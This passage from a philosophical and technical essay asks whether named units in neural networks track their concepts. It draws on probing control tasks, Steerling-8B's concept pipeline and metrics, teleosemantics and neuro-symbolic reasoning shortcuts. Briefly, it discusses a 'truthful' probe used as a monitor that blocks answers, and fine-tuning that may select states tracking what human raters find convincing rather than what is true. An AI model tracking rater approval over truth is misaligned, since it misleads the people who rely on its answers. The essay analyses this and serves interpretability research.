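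$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.16$$

The network is the same in both cases. How reliable a unit is depends on the setting, so an accuracy figure is of little use to an operator whose roads differ from those in the test set.

### Annotations and random labels

The usual evidence that a label tracks its concept is accuracy on annotated examples held out from training. Koh and colleagues used this accuracy to compare their bottlenecks with probes, and Bau and colleagues' overlap score provides the same kind of evidence for regions of an image.

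In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned the idea into an explicit test of whether a network is "grounded". They generated pictures of simple shapes in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combines one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge. A system passes if it names every picture correctly. They drew up 1,000 sets of background details, such as the positions and sizes of the shapes, and rendered each set in all 18 classes, so two pictures could differ in the roundness of the shapes and almost nothing else. The networks did very well. In a separate study with 150 people, the majority answer matched the official name only 63% of the time, partly because the fuzzy edges were hard to see. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that the test does not examine the representations that produce the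 names, and their further tests did not establish whether those representations cause the network's answers.

Probes need an additional check because a probe does some learning of its own. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out that a powerful enough probe can learn any labelling if the activations preserve the input. They studied probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, on ELMo, a language model that represents each word of a sentence by a list of numbers. They also set a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary receives one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it appears. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise the word and remember its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

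| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, since the same probe learned random tags almost as well. In a second task, the probe had to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. The large probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on a random version, in which each word was randomly assigned to always attach to itself, to the first word or to the last. Dropout, the most popular way of limiting a probe's complexity, did not reliably help.

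Ranking probes by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so a probe there can rely on memorizing the output for each word.

Other researchers accept the need for a control but dispute this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that because the control task gives each word a single tag, the best model for it is a pure memoriser and the task looks nothing like natural language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, roughly the length of the shortest code that could transmit the labels to someone who has the activations.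 It reports that, unlike selectivity, this measure does not require careful tuning of the probe.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case in which a control task gave a misleading result. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model itself, learned random tags with 74.48% accuracy, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. This gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had shown the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the control task's assumption that activations cannot already encode a random labelling.

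Even a perfect control task only keeps an operator from crediting the network with something the probe memorised. It doesn't detect when a probe finds the wrong property in the activations. If every true statement in the training set had a confident tone, a "truthful" probe could be highly selective and still track tone.

### How Steerling-8B got its names

Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters from Guide Labs, is an ambitious recent attempt to make named units track their concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a variable in the model paired with a "semantic card" for people to read. The card holds a short label, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words. One of the paper's conditions for an interpretable model is that each card accurately describes what its variable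 encodes, which is what an operator needs from a label.

Guide Labs produced the cards before it trained the model, using a pipeline called Atlas. Software first split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, most a few sentences long. An existing language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct, gave each chunk about 10 to 15 free-form tags. A passage about a Pokémon game, for example, received "shiny-mechanics" and "how-to". This produced about 14 million different tags. Atlas turned each tag into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning and sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" should end up together. The Mistral model scored how coherent each cluster was. Atlas dropped about 17,000 low-scoring clusters, and the Mistral model named and described the rest. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts. Guide Labs then added about 126 labels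 for tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to AI alignment, bringing the total to 33,732.

To label the whole training corpus, the team trained a smaller model, the annotator, on 2.3 million of the tagged chunks. The annotator then marked concepts in about 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). The team trained it only on positive examples, because a chunk might contain a concept that the Mistral model had not tagged.

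The Mistral model also scored the results from 1 (concept absent) to 5 (central to the text). The annotator's labels on unseen chunks averaged 2.94, where 3 means "moderately present", and the concepts that chunks had inherited from their original tags averaged 3.50. Guide Labs counted any score of 2 or more as a success, but the judge's instructions define a 2 as a tangential or surface-level connection. On small samples that people also rated, the human scores were about 0.4 higher than the judge's. Steerling-8B therefore learned its concepts from labels that often fit the text only loosely.

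### Named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder

Inside Steerling-8B, the concept module sits just before the output head, the last layer, which gives every possible token a score. At each position in the text, the body of the network produces a list of activations $h$. The module rewrites it as a sum:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

The number $k_i$, between 0 and 1, is the activation of named concept $i$, and $K_i$ is a direction the model has learned for that concept. The second sum represents roughly 100,000 unnamed concepts in the same way, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder not captured by either sum. Because the output head is linear, the score of any token is exactly the sum of the contributions from each concept and from the remainder.

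The unnamed channel exists because no fixed list of concepts captures everything a model needs to predict text. The channel learns to reproduce what remains of $h$ after subtracting the concepts the annotator marked, and a penalty discourages it from repeating what the named concepts already contain. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each position, so an operator who asks why it chose a word will usually see both kinds in the answer.

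The annotator's labels apply to a whole chunk and don't show which words express the concept. Steerling-8B learns by filling in tokens that the training procedure has hidden, and for each concept the procedure combines the unit's values $k_t$ over the hidden tokens of a chunk:

$$k^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

Three tokens with values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.928. A strong response at any one token is therefore enough to match the label, even if that token has little to do with the concept.

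### What the four metrics compare

Madsen and colleagues define four metrics of interpretability. Guide Labs chose them and ran the tests itself. Concept loss measures how far the named units disagree with the annotator's labels on unseen text. Independence loss measures how strongly the named and unnamed parts of the sum vary together. Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts instead of the remainder. If the named part contributes $a$ to the score, the unnamed part $b$ and the remainder $c$, it is

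$$\frac{|a| + |b|}{|a| + |b| + |c|}$$

Known concept alignment measures how well a concept's label and description match the tokens whose scores the direction $K_i$ raises most. The Mistral model rates this match from 1 to 5.

| Metric | Better when | Depends on the wording of the names? | After pretraining | Finished base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | no | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
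| Independence loss | lower | no | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | higher | no | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment | higher | yes | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

If somebody shuffled the names after training, the first three scores would stay the same. Concept loss comes closest to the tracking view, but it measures how well the units track the annotator's labels rather than the concepts themselves. Its value is also hard to interpret. The annotator assigned about 8.3 concepts per chunk in its own held-out test. If that rate is typical, a model that ignored the text and gave each of the 33,732 labels a probability of 8.3/33,732 would have a concept loss of about 0.0023. The published figure of 0.002 is not obviously much better, though the comparison is rough because that figure has only one significant digit.

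Concept contribution includes the unnamed concepts, so a model that made little use of the named ones could still score well on it.

Alignment is the only metric that uses a concept's name, but it measures how well the name fits the words the concept makes more likely. Tracking depends on which texts activate the concept. A "missing pets" unit that promoted "leash" and "vet" would probably score well even if every text about animals activated it. The model that judges alignment also named the concepts, so it might repeat any mistakes it made in naming them. In the models' favour, the ordinary training objective doesn't directly reward alignment. The finished model did get some direct training for alignment, in four short phases that pushed concepts towards their characteristic words and were meant to make the model easier to steer, but its alignment barely changed during that stage.

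### The study of human readers

Madsen and colleagues recognise that a language model can fluently name a cluster that no person would recognise as a concept, and that another model may then accept the name. To test for this, they took 100 concepts and listed the words that are unusually common in chunks annotated with each one, relative to their overall frequency. Nine people saw only these lists, wrote their own names for them, and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They thought so in 55% of responses, were unsure in 27%, and found the words incoherent or noisy in 17%.

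Eight people then rated how well names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names from different concepts with similar labels averaged 2.72, and names from neighbouring concepts in a library classification averaged 2.08.

The near-miss names make this a much better test than asking people whether a name sounds reasonable, and the results are good evidence that Atlas names usually suit the word lists. The lead over human names is less informative, because the Mistral model had 50 to 100 tags to work from and the people had only the list of words. The 34 concepts tested are also about 0.1% of the library. Madsen and colleagues say that the study validates their labelling method, not each individual concept.

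For an operator, the main limitation is that the study did not involve Steerling-8B. The word lists came from annotated text, so the study connects the names with the annotations, and concept loss then connects the annotations with the units. Dretske insisted on certainty because small errors can add up across the links of such a chain. None of the four metrics compares a unit's activation on new passages with people's judgments of whether the named concept is present, which would be a direct test.

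### The claim that interpretability improves with scale

Madsen and colleagues also claim that models of this design become easier to understand as they grow. They trained smaller models with the concept module over three orders of magnitude of computing power, both as diffusion models like Steerling-8B and as ordinary language models that write from left to right. They fitted a curve to each metric $m$ as a function of computing power $C$:

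$$m(C) = e \pm A\,C^{-\beta}$$

Here $e$ is the value the metric approaches with unlimited compute, and $A$ and $\beta$ set how quickly it gets there. All four metrics improved with scale in both kinds of model. The curves explained half to three quarters of the variation between models. A more detailed fit, which treated parameter count and amount of training text separately, explained 62% to 94%. In this fit, larger models appeared to do better on the two losses, while more text appeared to improve alignment.

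The predictions for the full-sized model were mostly close. The simple curves predicted a contribution of 0.915 and an alignment of 3.87, slightly better than the actual 0.876 and 3.77. They also predicted an independence loss of 2.16, so the paper presents the actual 1.55 as better than expected. But the more detailed fit predicted 0.62, which makes the same result much worse than expected. During Steerling-8B's pretraining, alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and then fell, while independence loss rose sharply in the final third. The team blames that rise on a schedule that hid too many tokens when the model was relying more on its own predicted concepts.

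The trend across the smaller models seems real, but an improving concept loss is roughly what anyone would expect, because larger networks generally fit their labels better. A larger model would also follow a careless annotator more closely. (Guide Labs tested steering as well, which is evidence of another kind.)

### Pedestrians and mannequins

Suppose the car's "pedestrian" unit comes on for every pedestrian, for every mannequin in a shop window, and for nothing else. An engineer would say that it gets the mannequins wrong. In "Semantics, Wisconsin Style" (1984) and again in *Psychosemantics* (1987), the philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what could justify saying so on a view like Dretske's. By Dretske's definition, the unit carries the information that a pedestrian or a mannequin is present, but not that a pedestrian is present, since the cause might be a mannequin. If a label should name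 what the feature tracks, the right label is "pedestrian or mannequin", and the unit's response to mannequins is not a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem because the label that removes the error is a disjunction, two concepts joined by "or".

Any error can be removed in the same way, by widening the label to include it. If pedestrians caused 970 of 1,000 alarms, mannequins 20 and scarecrows 10, the label "pedestrian" would be right 97% of the time. Adding mannequins to the label would raise this to 99%, and adding scarecrows as well would raise it to 100%. At the extreme, the label "whatever turns this unit on" is always correct but useless.

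If a unit labeled "pedestrian" also responds to mannequins, an operator can either retrain it to ignore them or change the label. Either will make the label match the feature. Retraining is clearly the right choice for someone who wants a pedestrian detector, but it is more expensive, and how well the unit tracks a concept gives her no reason to prefer it.

Standard evaluations avoid the problem by using an outside criterion. In Lovering and Pavlick's test, the experimenters specify the true name of every picture and count any other answer as an error. This is reasonable, but it means their intentions determine which answers are wrong, and the tracking record only shows how often those answers occur. As with the wolves, a test set without mannequins would give the unit the same score under either name. In Steerling-8B, the annotator provides the criterion. If it regularly marked "missing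 pets" in passages about stolen bicycles, a unit that reproduced those labels would have a lower concept loss than one that responded only to pets.

### Dretske's learning period

In his book, Dretske proposed that a symbol gets its meaning during a learning period. A child learning the word "robin" sees examples, and a teacher corrects her until some internal state of hers responds to robins and not to other birds. The information this state carries at the end of the lessons fixes what it means. If she later sees a different bird in poor light and the same state occurs, it still means "robin", so it is false.

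Dretske's appeal to a learning period seems to suit neural networks well. Fodor complained that nobody can say in a principled way when a child's learning period ends, but a network's training ends with the last change to its weights. Even that can be less clear in practice, since Steerling-8B went through three stages of training, with annotated concepts in each. If the "pedestrian" unit learned from pictures of pedestrians and empty streets, with no mannequins among them, Dretske could say that it means "pedestrian" and misrepresents a mannequin as a pedestrian when it responds to a shop window.

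Fodor's more serious objection is that the unit would have responded to a mannequin if one had appeared in a training picture. So the unit was already disposed to respond to both pedestrians and mannequins, and the dataset lacked mannequins only by accident. Dretske could insist on the narrowest description that fits all the training examples, but this may be too narrow. If every picture was taken in one city in daylight, the unit would mean "pedestrian in this city in daylight", and responding to a pedestrian at night would be a mistake.

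A defender could also reply that an annotator who came across a mannequin would have marked it "no pedestrian", and that training would then have changed the unit. That may be true, but the correction never took place, so it had no effect on the weights. Suppose two operators train identical networks on the same pictures with the same labels. One wants to detect pedestrians, while the other fits out shops and wants to count human figures, including mannequins. If the pictures contain no mannequins, both operators end up with exactly the same unit. The learning period gives that unit one meaning, so at least one operator's label for it is wrong, and the training record isn't enough to determine which.

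## The view that the system must also use the feature as its label says

The car's operator and the shopfitter may have the same unit, and its accuracy does not show whose label is right. Dretske's notion of information does not help, because a state cannot carry false information in his sense, as Goldstein and Levinstein note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). If representing pedestrians just meant carrying this kind of information about them, the unit could never be wrong about them. Other notions of information are less strict, but a loose enough one counts every correlation as information.

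On a more demanding view, a feature represents pedestrians only if it carries information about them and the rest of the system uses it because it does. Suppose a steering network contains a unit that comes on whenever a pedestrian is in view, but no later layer reads it. The unit would pass any accuracy test, but deleting it would not change how the car drives, so on this view it does not represent pedestrians. A unit that makes the car brake, and that came to do so because it indicated pedestrians, does represent them. Such a unit has a function that it can fail to perform, so it can be wrong, as it is when it makes the car brake for a mannequin.

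### What a state is for

The view draws on teleosemantics, a family of theories about what gives a mental state its content, or what the state is about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories hold that content depends at least partly on functions. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* defines a thing's function as the effect that explains why natural selection favoured it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why natural selection favoured hearts. A heart that has stopped still has this function and is failing to perform it, whereas a silent heart that pumped well would not be failing at anything.

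The same reasoning applies to signals. Suppose a pattern of brain activity helped ancestral frogs thrive by carrying information about flies. The pattern then has the function of carrying that information in frogs today. It represents flies, and it misrepresents when something else triggers it. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) uses this example to explain the standard theory before rejecting it for artificial systems.

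Dretske adopted a theory of this kind in his later work. A strip of two metals bends as the temperature changes, so its shape carries information about temperature even when nothing uses it. An engineer who wires the strip to a furnace for this reason gives it the function of indicating temperature. He argued that learning can give a state inside an animal such a function in much the same way, when the state comes to control a movement because of what it indicates.

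Ruth Millikan, whose 1984 book founded teleosemantics, determined what a signal means by looking at whatever uses it. Beavers slap the water with their tails when they sense danger, and other beavers dive. Diving helps them only if there is danger, so the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about prey animals, for which seeing many predators that aren't there is less dangerous than missing a real one. A label can therefore be right for a very unreliable feature. This is an odd result for an operator, who wants the right label and a reliable feature, but it separates two faults that an accuracy score combines, a wrong label and an unreliable feature.

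Neural networks did not evolve, so teleosemantics applies to them only if training can also create functions. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argued in 2018 that learning and design can create functions when internal states reliably guide successful behaviour. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) presents his account as a response to the "Swampman" thought experiment, in which an exact physical copy of a person comes into existence by accident. The copy behaves like the original but has no history, so classical teleosemantics implies that its states are about nothing. A network whose random starting weights happened to match those of a trained one would raise the same problem. No test could tell the two networks apart, and it is hard to see why an operator should trust a label on one and not on the other.

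### How a language model could refer to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this kind of theory to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They ask whether the internal states of a model trained only on text can be about anything outside text, independently of the meaning that readers project onto them. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
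|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and the thing it is about | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | a concept and perceptions or movements | "football" and the feel of kicking a ball |
| Relational | a word and other words | "bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | two speakers' understanding of what they say | asking somebody to rephrase an ambiguous remark |
| Epistemic | an expression and a store of facts | a medical program that looks up symptoms in a database |

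They hold that only referential grounding can solve the problem, because the other kinds connect representations only to other representations. A perception of a football has to be about footballs before it can make the word "football" about them, and the entries in a medical database need meanings of their own. They also make this objection to Harnad, whose icons and category detectors they classify as sensorimotor grounding. The objection seems a little harsh, because Harnad's detectors respond to objects and learn from feedback. But he did not explain in any detail why the connection between an icon and an object amounts to meaning.

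Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant, the "sensorigraph", that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of millions of such recordings would have the richest possible connections between words, sights and movements. But like a language model, it would learn only from data that people had produced through their own dealings with the world. The recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as a difference of degree.

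Their own account has two conditions. The first is that a state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain. They argue that text meets this condition because the people who write it perceive things and act on them. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, yet we can think about it because of what others have said and written. The way a model arranges its representations can also mirror the world. Given some colour names with their numerical codes, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, produced good codes for names that were not among the examples. But the authors do not think that such a resemblance is enough for reference, since it is easy to find some mapping between two sets of things. (Putnam's reshuffled language is built on one.)

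The other condition is that training must have selected the state because it carried this information. Predicting the next word does not obviously meet this condition, because a prediction is right or wrong depending on the text alone. The argument that language models can meet it relies mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In the most familiar method, people rank the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the chatbot's weights change so that its answers score higher. If the raters rank answers partly by whether they are true, success depends on the world. States that help the model give true answers persist because of the information they carry, and a state that leads to a false answer has failed to perform the function it was selected for.

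In a 2026 post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that text prediction alone may be enough in limited domains. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may track the positions of the pieces because this improves its predictions. They do not think that a camera or a robot body adds anything by itself. A language model that sends commands to a separate robot controller gains no new ability to refer to things, since the robot's successes and failures never shaped the model's states. Newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, are more interesting because their training connects perception, action and success. By this standard, the camera in the driving model matters less than one might expect, because the model learns from annotated frames and never from whether a car hit anyone. Success in its training means agreeing with the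 annotators.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem is still unsolved. One reason to doubt the argument from fine-tuning is that the chatbot's training gets its connection to the world from the human raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière can partly answer this, because they ask whether a model's states have meanings that don't depend on a reader's interpretation. States can have such meanings even if people helped to supply them, just as most of us got our concept of uranium from others. But this doesn't settle which meaning the states have. Where the raters were mistaken, training rewarded the answer they believed. If this happened often enough, it selected states for tracking what raters find convincing, and an operator who labelled such a state "truthful" would be wrong on this view's own terms.

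### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Jacqueline Harding turned the view into tests that one can run on a network. *Representation in large language models* (2025) and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) both summarise her three criteria, which concern a pattern of activations $h$, a property $Z$ of the input, and a task:

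- **Information:** $h$ carries information about $Z$.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for $h$ to be wrong about $Z$.

Harding works these out in terms of probes and other techniques for examining a network's internal mechanisms. Suppose a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is", and $Z$ is whether the subject is singular or plural. A probe that can read $Z$ from the activations, and that does much better than a suitable control, is evidence of information. To test for use, one can delete what the probe found. If the probe reads the activations along a direction $w$ of length 1, the edited activations are

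$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

Since $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every sentence, the probe can no longer tell singular from plural. If the model then starts to choose the wrong verb, it was probably using the deleted information. If its choices stay the same, it may not have been using that direction, or it may be getting the same information from elsewhere. To test for misrepresentation, one can take a sentence with a plural subject and add back the amount of $w$ typical of singular subjects, without changing the sentence. If the model now continues with "is", it behaves as if it had misrepresented the subject as singular.

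The other two works doubt that the last criterion, the possibility of error, is needed. Harding includes it on the grounds that representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation should explain its failures. *Representation in large language models* replies that neither explains anything alone, so the possibility of error should not be a criterion for deciding whether something is a representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* calls the criterion redundant for its own purposes. It does seem to add little as a test, because an experimenter who can induce a particular error has already shown that the system uses the information. But an operator still needs to distinguish right responses from wrong ones, because otherwise there is no reason to retrain a unit instead of renaming it.

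The tests alone do not show whether a network has made an error or is computing something slightly different. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that matches a simple circuit on every input except one. We could say that the network misrepresents that input, or we could describe a slightly different circuit with a variable that agrees with the network on that input too, which leaves no error to explain. The simpler circuit is the better description only if we already know what the network should have done.

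This is easy to know for grammar, where an experimenter can say which verb is correct, but harder for a label such as "truthful". *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* notes that nobody knows the overall procedure by which a language model would turn its beliefs into answers. If making a supposed belief less accurate makes the model's answers worse, the paper accepts that as evidence of use. Harding's criteria also apply to one task at a time, which *Representation in large language models* considers a drawback in a general theory, but this seems to be an advantage for an operator. A car might use its "pedestrian" unit for braking and ignore it when choosing a lane, and the label would then be a good guide only to its braking.

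### Applying the view to the three ways of naming

None of these works classifies labelled features by how people attached the labels, so applying the view to bottlenecks, found features and probes goes beyond what its defenders have argued.

A bottleneck unit has the clearest function. The concept loss makes its function to indicate what the annotators marked, and the part of the model that computes the answer uses its output. In BDD-OIA, the annotators marked only the pedestrians who made the car stop, so a unit that ignored a crowded crossing at a red light would be working properly, and its label would be wrong.

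A bottleneck unit can also acquire a function unrelated to its name. In joint training, part of its function may be to help the model choose the right action, and that part grows as $\lambda$ shrinks. Even in sequential training, the rest of the model learns to use whatever the unit's output contains, which may be more than the concept.

When somebody names a unit after training, the unit's only function comes from the task the network was trained on. Bau and colleagues' table-lamp unit formed in a network learning to classify places. Its function may be to indicate lamps, but it could also be to indicate bedside furniture or anything else that helps tell a bedroom from a kitchen. The name is a guess about a function the unit already has, and English may have no word for that function. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that a network's states have "alien" contents,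 which follow whatever was useful in training and don't match human concepts. The guess is even less direct with a sparse autoencoder, because training selected its dictionary entries for reconstructing the model's activations, and the model itself does not use them.

A probe's output has no function inside the network, because the network never receives it. The activations that the probe reads may have a function, but if so it came from the network's own training, and we can't infer that function from the probe's accuracy. If somebody connected the probe to a monitor that blocks an answer whenever the "truthful" score is low, the score would have a function in the combined system, like the metal strip wired to the furnace. This would justify the label as a description of what the monitor is for, but it would not show that the model itself represents truth.

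### The frog's other candidates

The main objection to teleosemantics, according to PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content*, is that functions are too indeterminate to fix content. Most of the small, dark, moving things near ancestral frogs were flies, and flies were food, so a detector for one was in practice a detector for the others. Its function could be to find flies, food or small dark things. If it is to find small dark things, a frog that snaps at an air-gun pellet has made no mistake about what it saw. The PhilPapers entry adds that the leading defenders answer this objection in different ways. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* traces the objection to Fodor's 1990 work and says it did much to spread the idea that the project might be doomed.

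A natural reply is to ask which property was causally responsible. The philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy that lets only the smallest balls fall through its holes. If all the smallest balls are green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. This test probably rules out being a fly, since any equally nourishing insect would have served the frog as well. It leaves two candidates. Being small and dark explains why the frog's brain responded, and being food explains why the response was useful.

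A visual pattern likewise explains why a trained unit came on, while the annotator's mark explains why training favoured that response. Defenders of teleosemantics disagree about which of these determines what the state represents. The philosopher Karen Neander held that the frog's state is about the small, dark, moving things its visual system responds to. On Millikan's approach it is about food, because snapping benefits the frog only when it catches food. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes that what the states of artificial systems represent depends instead on what people use those systems for.

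| What fixes the function | The frog's state is about | The "pedestrian" unit is about | Responding to a mannequin is |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the detector off | small, dark, moving things | a visual pattern | correct, if the mannequin shows the pattern |
| What made the response worthwhile | food | whatever the annotators marked | undecided, if training included no mannequins |
| What people use the system for | (does not apply) | pedestrians, in a car | a mistake |

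Neander's answer is fairly determinate, but it would make almost every label on an image network wrong, and it counts few cases as errors. Millikan's answer works better for the frog than for the unit. Food nourishes a frog whatever anyone thinks, so which of its snaps were worthwhile is a matter of fact. In training, the only measure of success is agreement with the annotations, and if no frame contained a mannequin, the annotations do not determine whether a mannequin counts.

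*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* defines functions for both systems and their components. A system has the function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that, whatever its training task was. A component has the function of doing something if doing it helps the system perform its own function, even if nobody knows this. The paper's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because its minerals form structures that resist fracture. Forming these structures was the minerals' function, even though the Romans knew nothing about them. The paper uses this example against Hurshman (2024), who argued that the parts of an opaque network can't get functions from their engineers' intentions, because the engineers don't know what the parts do.

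This is the most useful of the three answers for an operator. It allows the same unit to have different functions for the shopfitter and the car's operator, so a response to a mannequin can be a success in the shop and an error on the road. It also avoids the Swampman problem, since a network with the right weights and no history can still have a use. The drawback is that the unit's content depends partly on people's purposes. Coelho Mollo and Millière wanted to avoid that dependence, but an operator does not need to.

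The account is less clear when a unit works badly. A component has the function of indicating pedestrians only if it helps the car by indicating them. If the unit responds to crossings and happens to detect most pedestrians that way, we could say that it indicates pedestrians poorly or crossings well. The philosopher Frances Egan, commenting on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, wrote that neither informational nor teleological theories pick out content as fine-grained as we assume mental states to have. An operator's purposes narrow the choice, but they don't seem to answer her objection completely.

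Unlike a frog, an operator can address this by changing the training history. If she adds frames with mannequins and labels them "no pedestrian", training will penalise a unit that responds to them, and a unit that learns to ignore them will have been shaped by the difference between mannequins and pedestrians. She needs to do this only for properties that don't always occur together where she uses the system, but she has to think of them first.

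Annotating the frames is essential here because the stopping rule treats the "pedestrian" and "red light" units identically. If training supplies only the correct actions, the model's use of the two units does not give one the function of finding pedestrians and the other the function of finding red lights.

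## The view that rules stated over the concepts fix their meaning

Annotating concepts is slow. A full set of concept annotations for BDD-OIA takes roughly 336,000 marks, 21 for each training frame, compared with 64,000 for its four actions. The operator already knows the traffic rules, so an alternative is to give the network those rules and train it on the correct actions alone, expecting each concept's name to end up attached to the right feature. If the car must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light, and the network has to get this right on thousands of frames, it seems that it must learn to detect both. On this view, a concept's name gets its meaning from the rules in which it appears, much as the rules of chess determine what a bishop is, whatever the piece looks like.

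Marconato and colleagues suggest in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that people readily assume rules fix the meaning of concepts because this holds in ordinary logic programming, where the programmer decides what each symbol stands for and uses it accordingly. Someone who writes a program to add two handwritten digits might create ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right. But a network that has to learn which images go with which symbols may use the first ten for the right digit and the others for the left, since the sum is the same either way.

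### How rules become a training signal

Systems that combine a trained network with explicit logical rules are called neuro-symbolic, and the kind that matters here is the neuro-symbolic predictor. It has two parts. The concept extractor is a neural network that takes an input $x$ and gives a probability $p(c \mid x)$ to every assignment $c$ of values to the named concepts. The inference layer then applies the rules $K$ to work out the answer $y$. In the most studied design, the probability of an answer is the total probability of all the assignments that are consistent with it:

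$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\;\mathbb{1}[(c, y) \text{ satisfies } K]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. (The general formula also divides by a constant, which is 1 if the rules allow exactly one answer for each assignment.)

In the opening example, where the units gave 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", the 0.92 probability of stopping is the sum of three combinations: 0.18 for both, 0.72 for a red light alone and 0.02 for a pedestrian alone. Training adjusts the extractor to raise the probability of the correct answer, so the score depends only on the total, not on how it is divided among the three combinations.

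Suppose the frame actually showed a pedestrian and a green light. The correct answer is still "stop", so training will push the probability of stopping from 0.92 towards 1. That probability is $1 - (1 - p_{\text{red}})(1 - p_{\text{ped}})$, so a small increase in "red light" raises it at a rate of $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, while an equal increase in "pedestrian" raises it at a rate of $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. Training therefore pushes "red light" up more strongly than "pedestrian", even though the light is green.

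Other designs use fuzzy logic, turn the rules into a penalty during training, or infer a plausible assignment from the correct answer. They can behave differently when the extractor is unsure, but they all give the same answer once it puts all its probability on one assignment. Choosing another design therefore does not remove the ambiguity.

### The car and the ambulance

The stopping rule treats "pedestrian" and "red light" identically, so a model can swap the two without ever choosing the wrong action. Similarly, if two chess pieces moved in exactly the same way, the rules would not determine which was which. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, in which the model obeys the rules and gives the right answers but has the wrong concepts. More data would not expose the mistake, even if the training set contained every combination of pedestrians and lights with no errors,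 because the correct model and the swapped one choose the same action in every frame.

The difference appears when someone reuses the concepts. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing them for an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency if nobody is in the road.

| What is in the road | Units that come on in the swapped model | Car | Ambulance should | Ambulance does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
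| Pedestrian only | "red light" | stops, correctly | stop | go |
| Red light only | "pedestrian" | stops, correctly | go | stop |
| Both | both | stops, correctly | stop | stop |
| Neither | neither | goes, correctly | go | go |

The ambulance drives at pedestrians and waits at empty crossings. A model may also merge the concepts, so that it predicts "red light" for either one and never predicts "pedestrian". The car still behaves correctly, but the ambulance now fails to stop even when a pedestrian and a red light are both present.

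Exchanging the labels would repair a clean swap but not the merged model, whose output doesn't distinguish a pedestrian from a red light. In both cases, the car's explanations are wrong even if the model is never used in an ambulance. When somebody steps into the road under a green light, the log records that the car stopped for a red one.

The swap resembles Putnam's reshuffled language, although Marconato and colleagues do not mention him. They relate shortcuts to Harnad's distinction between discrimination and identification. In their reading, a model with a shortcut discriminates well enough for its task but fails to identify the concepts.

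### Sums that do not determine the digits

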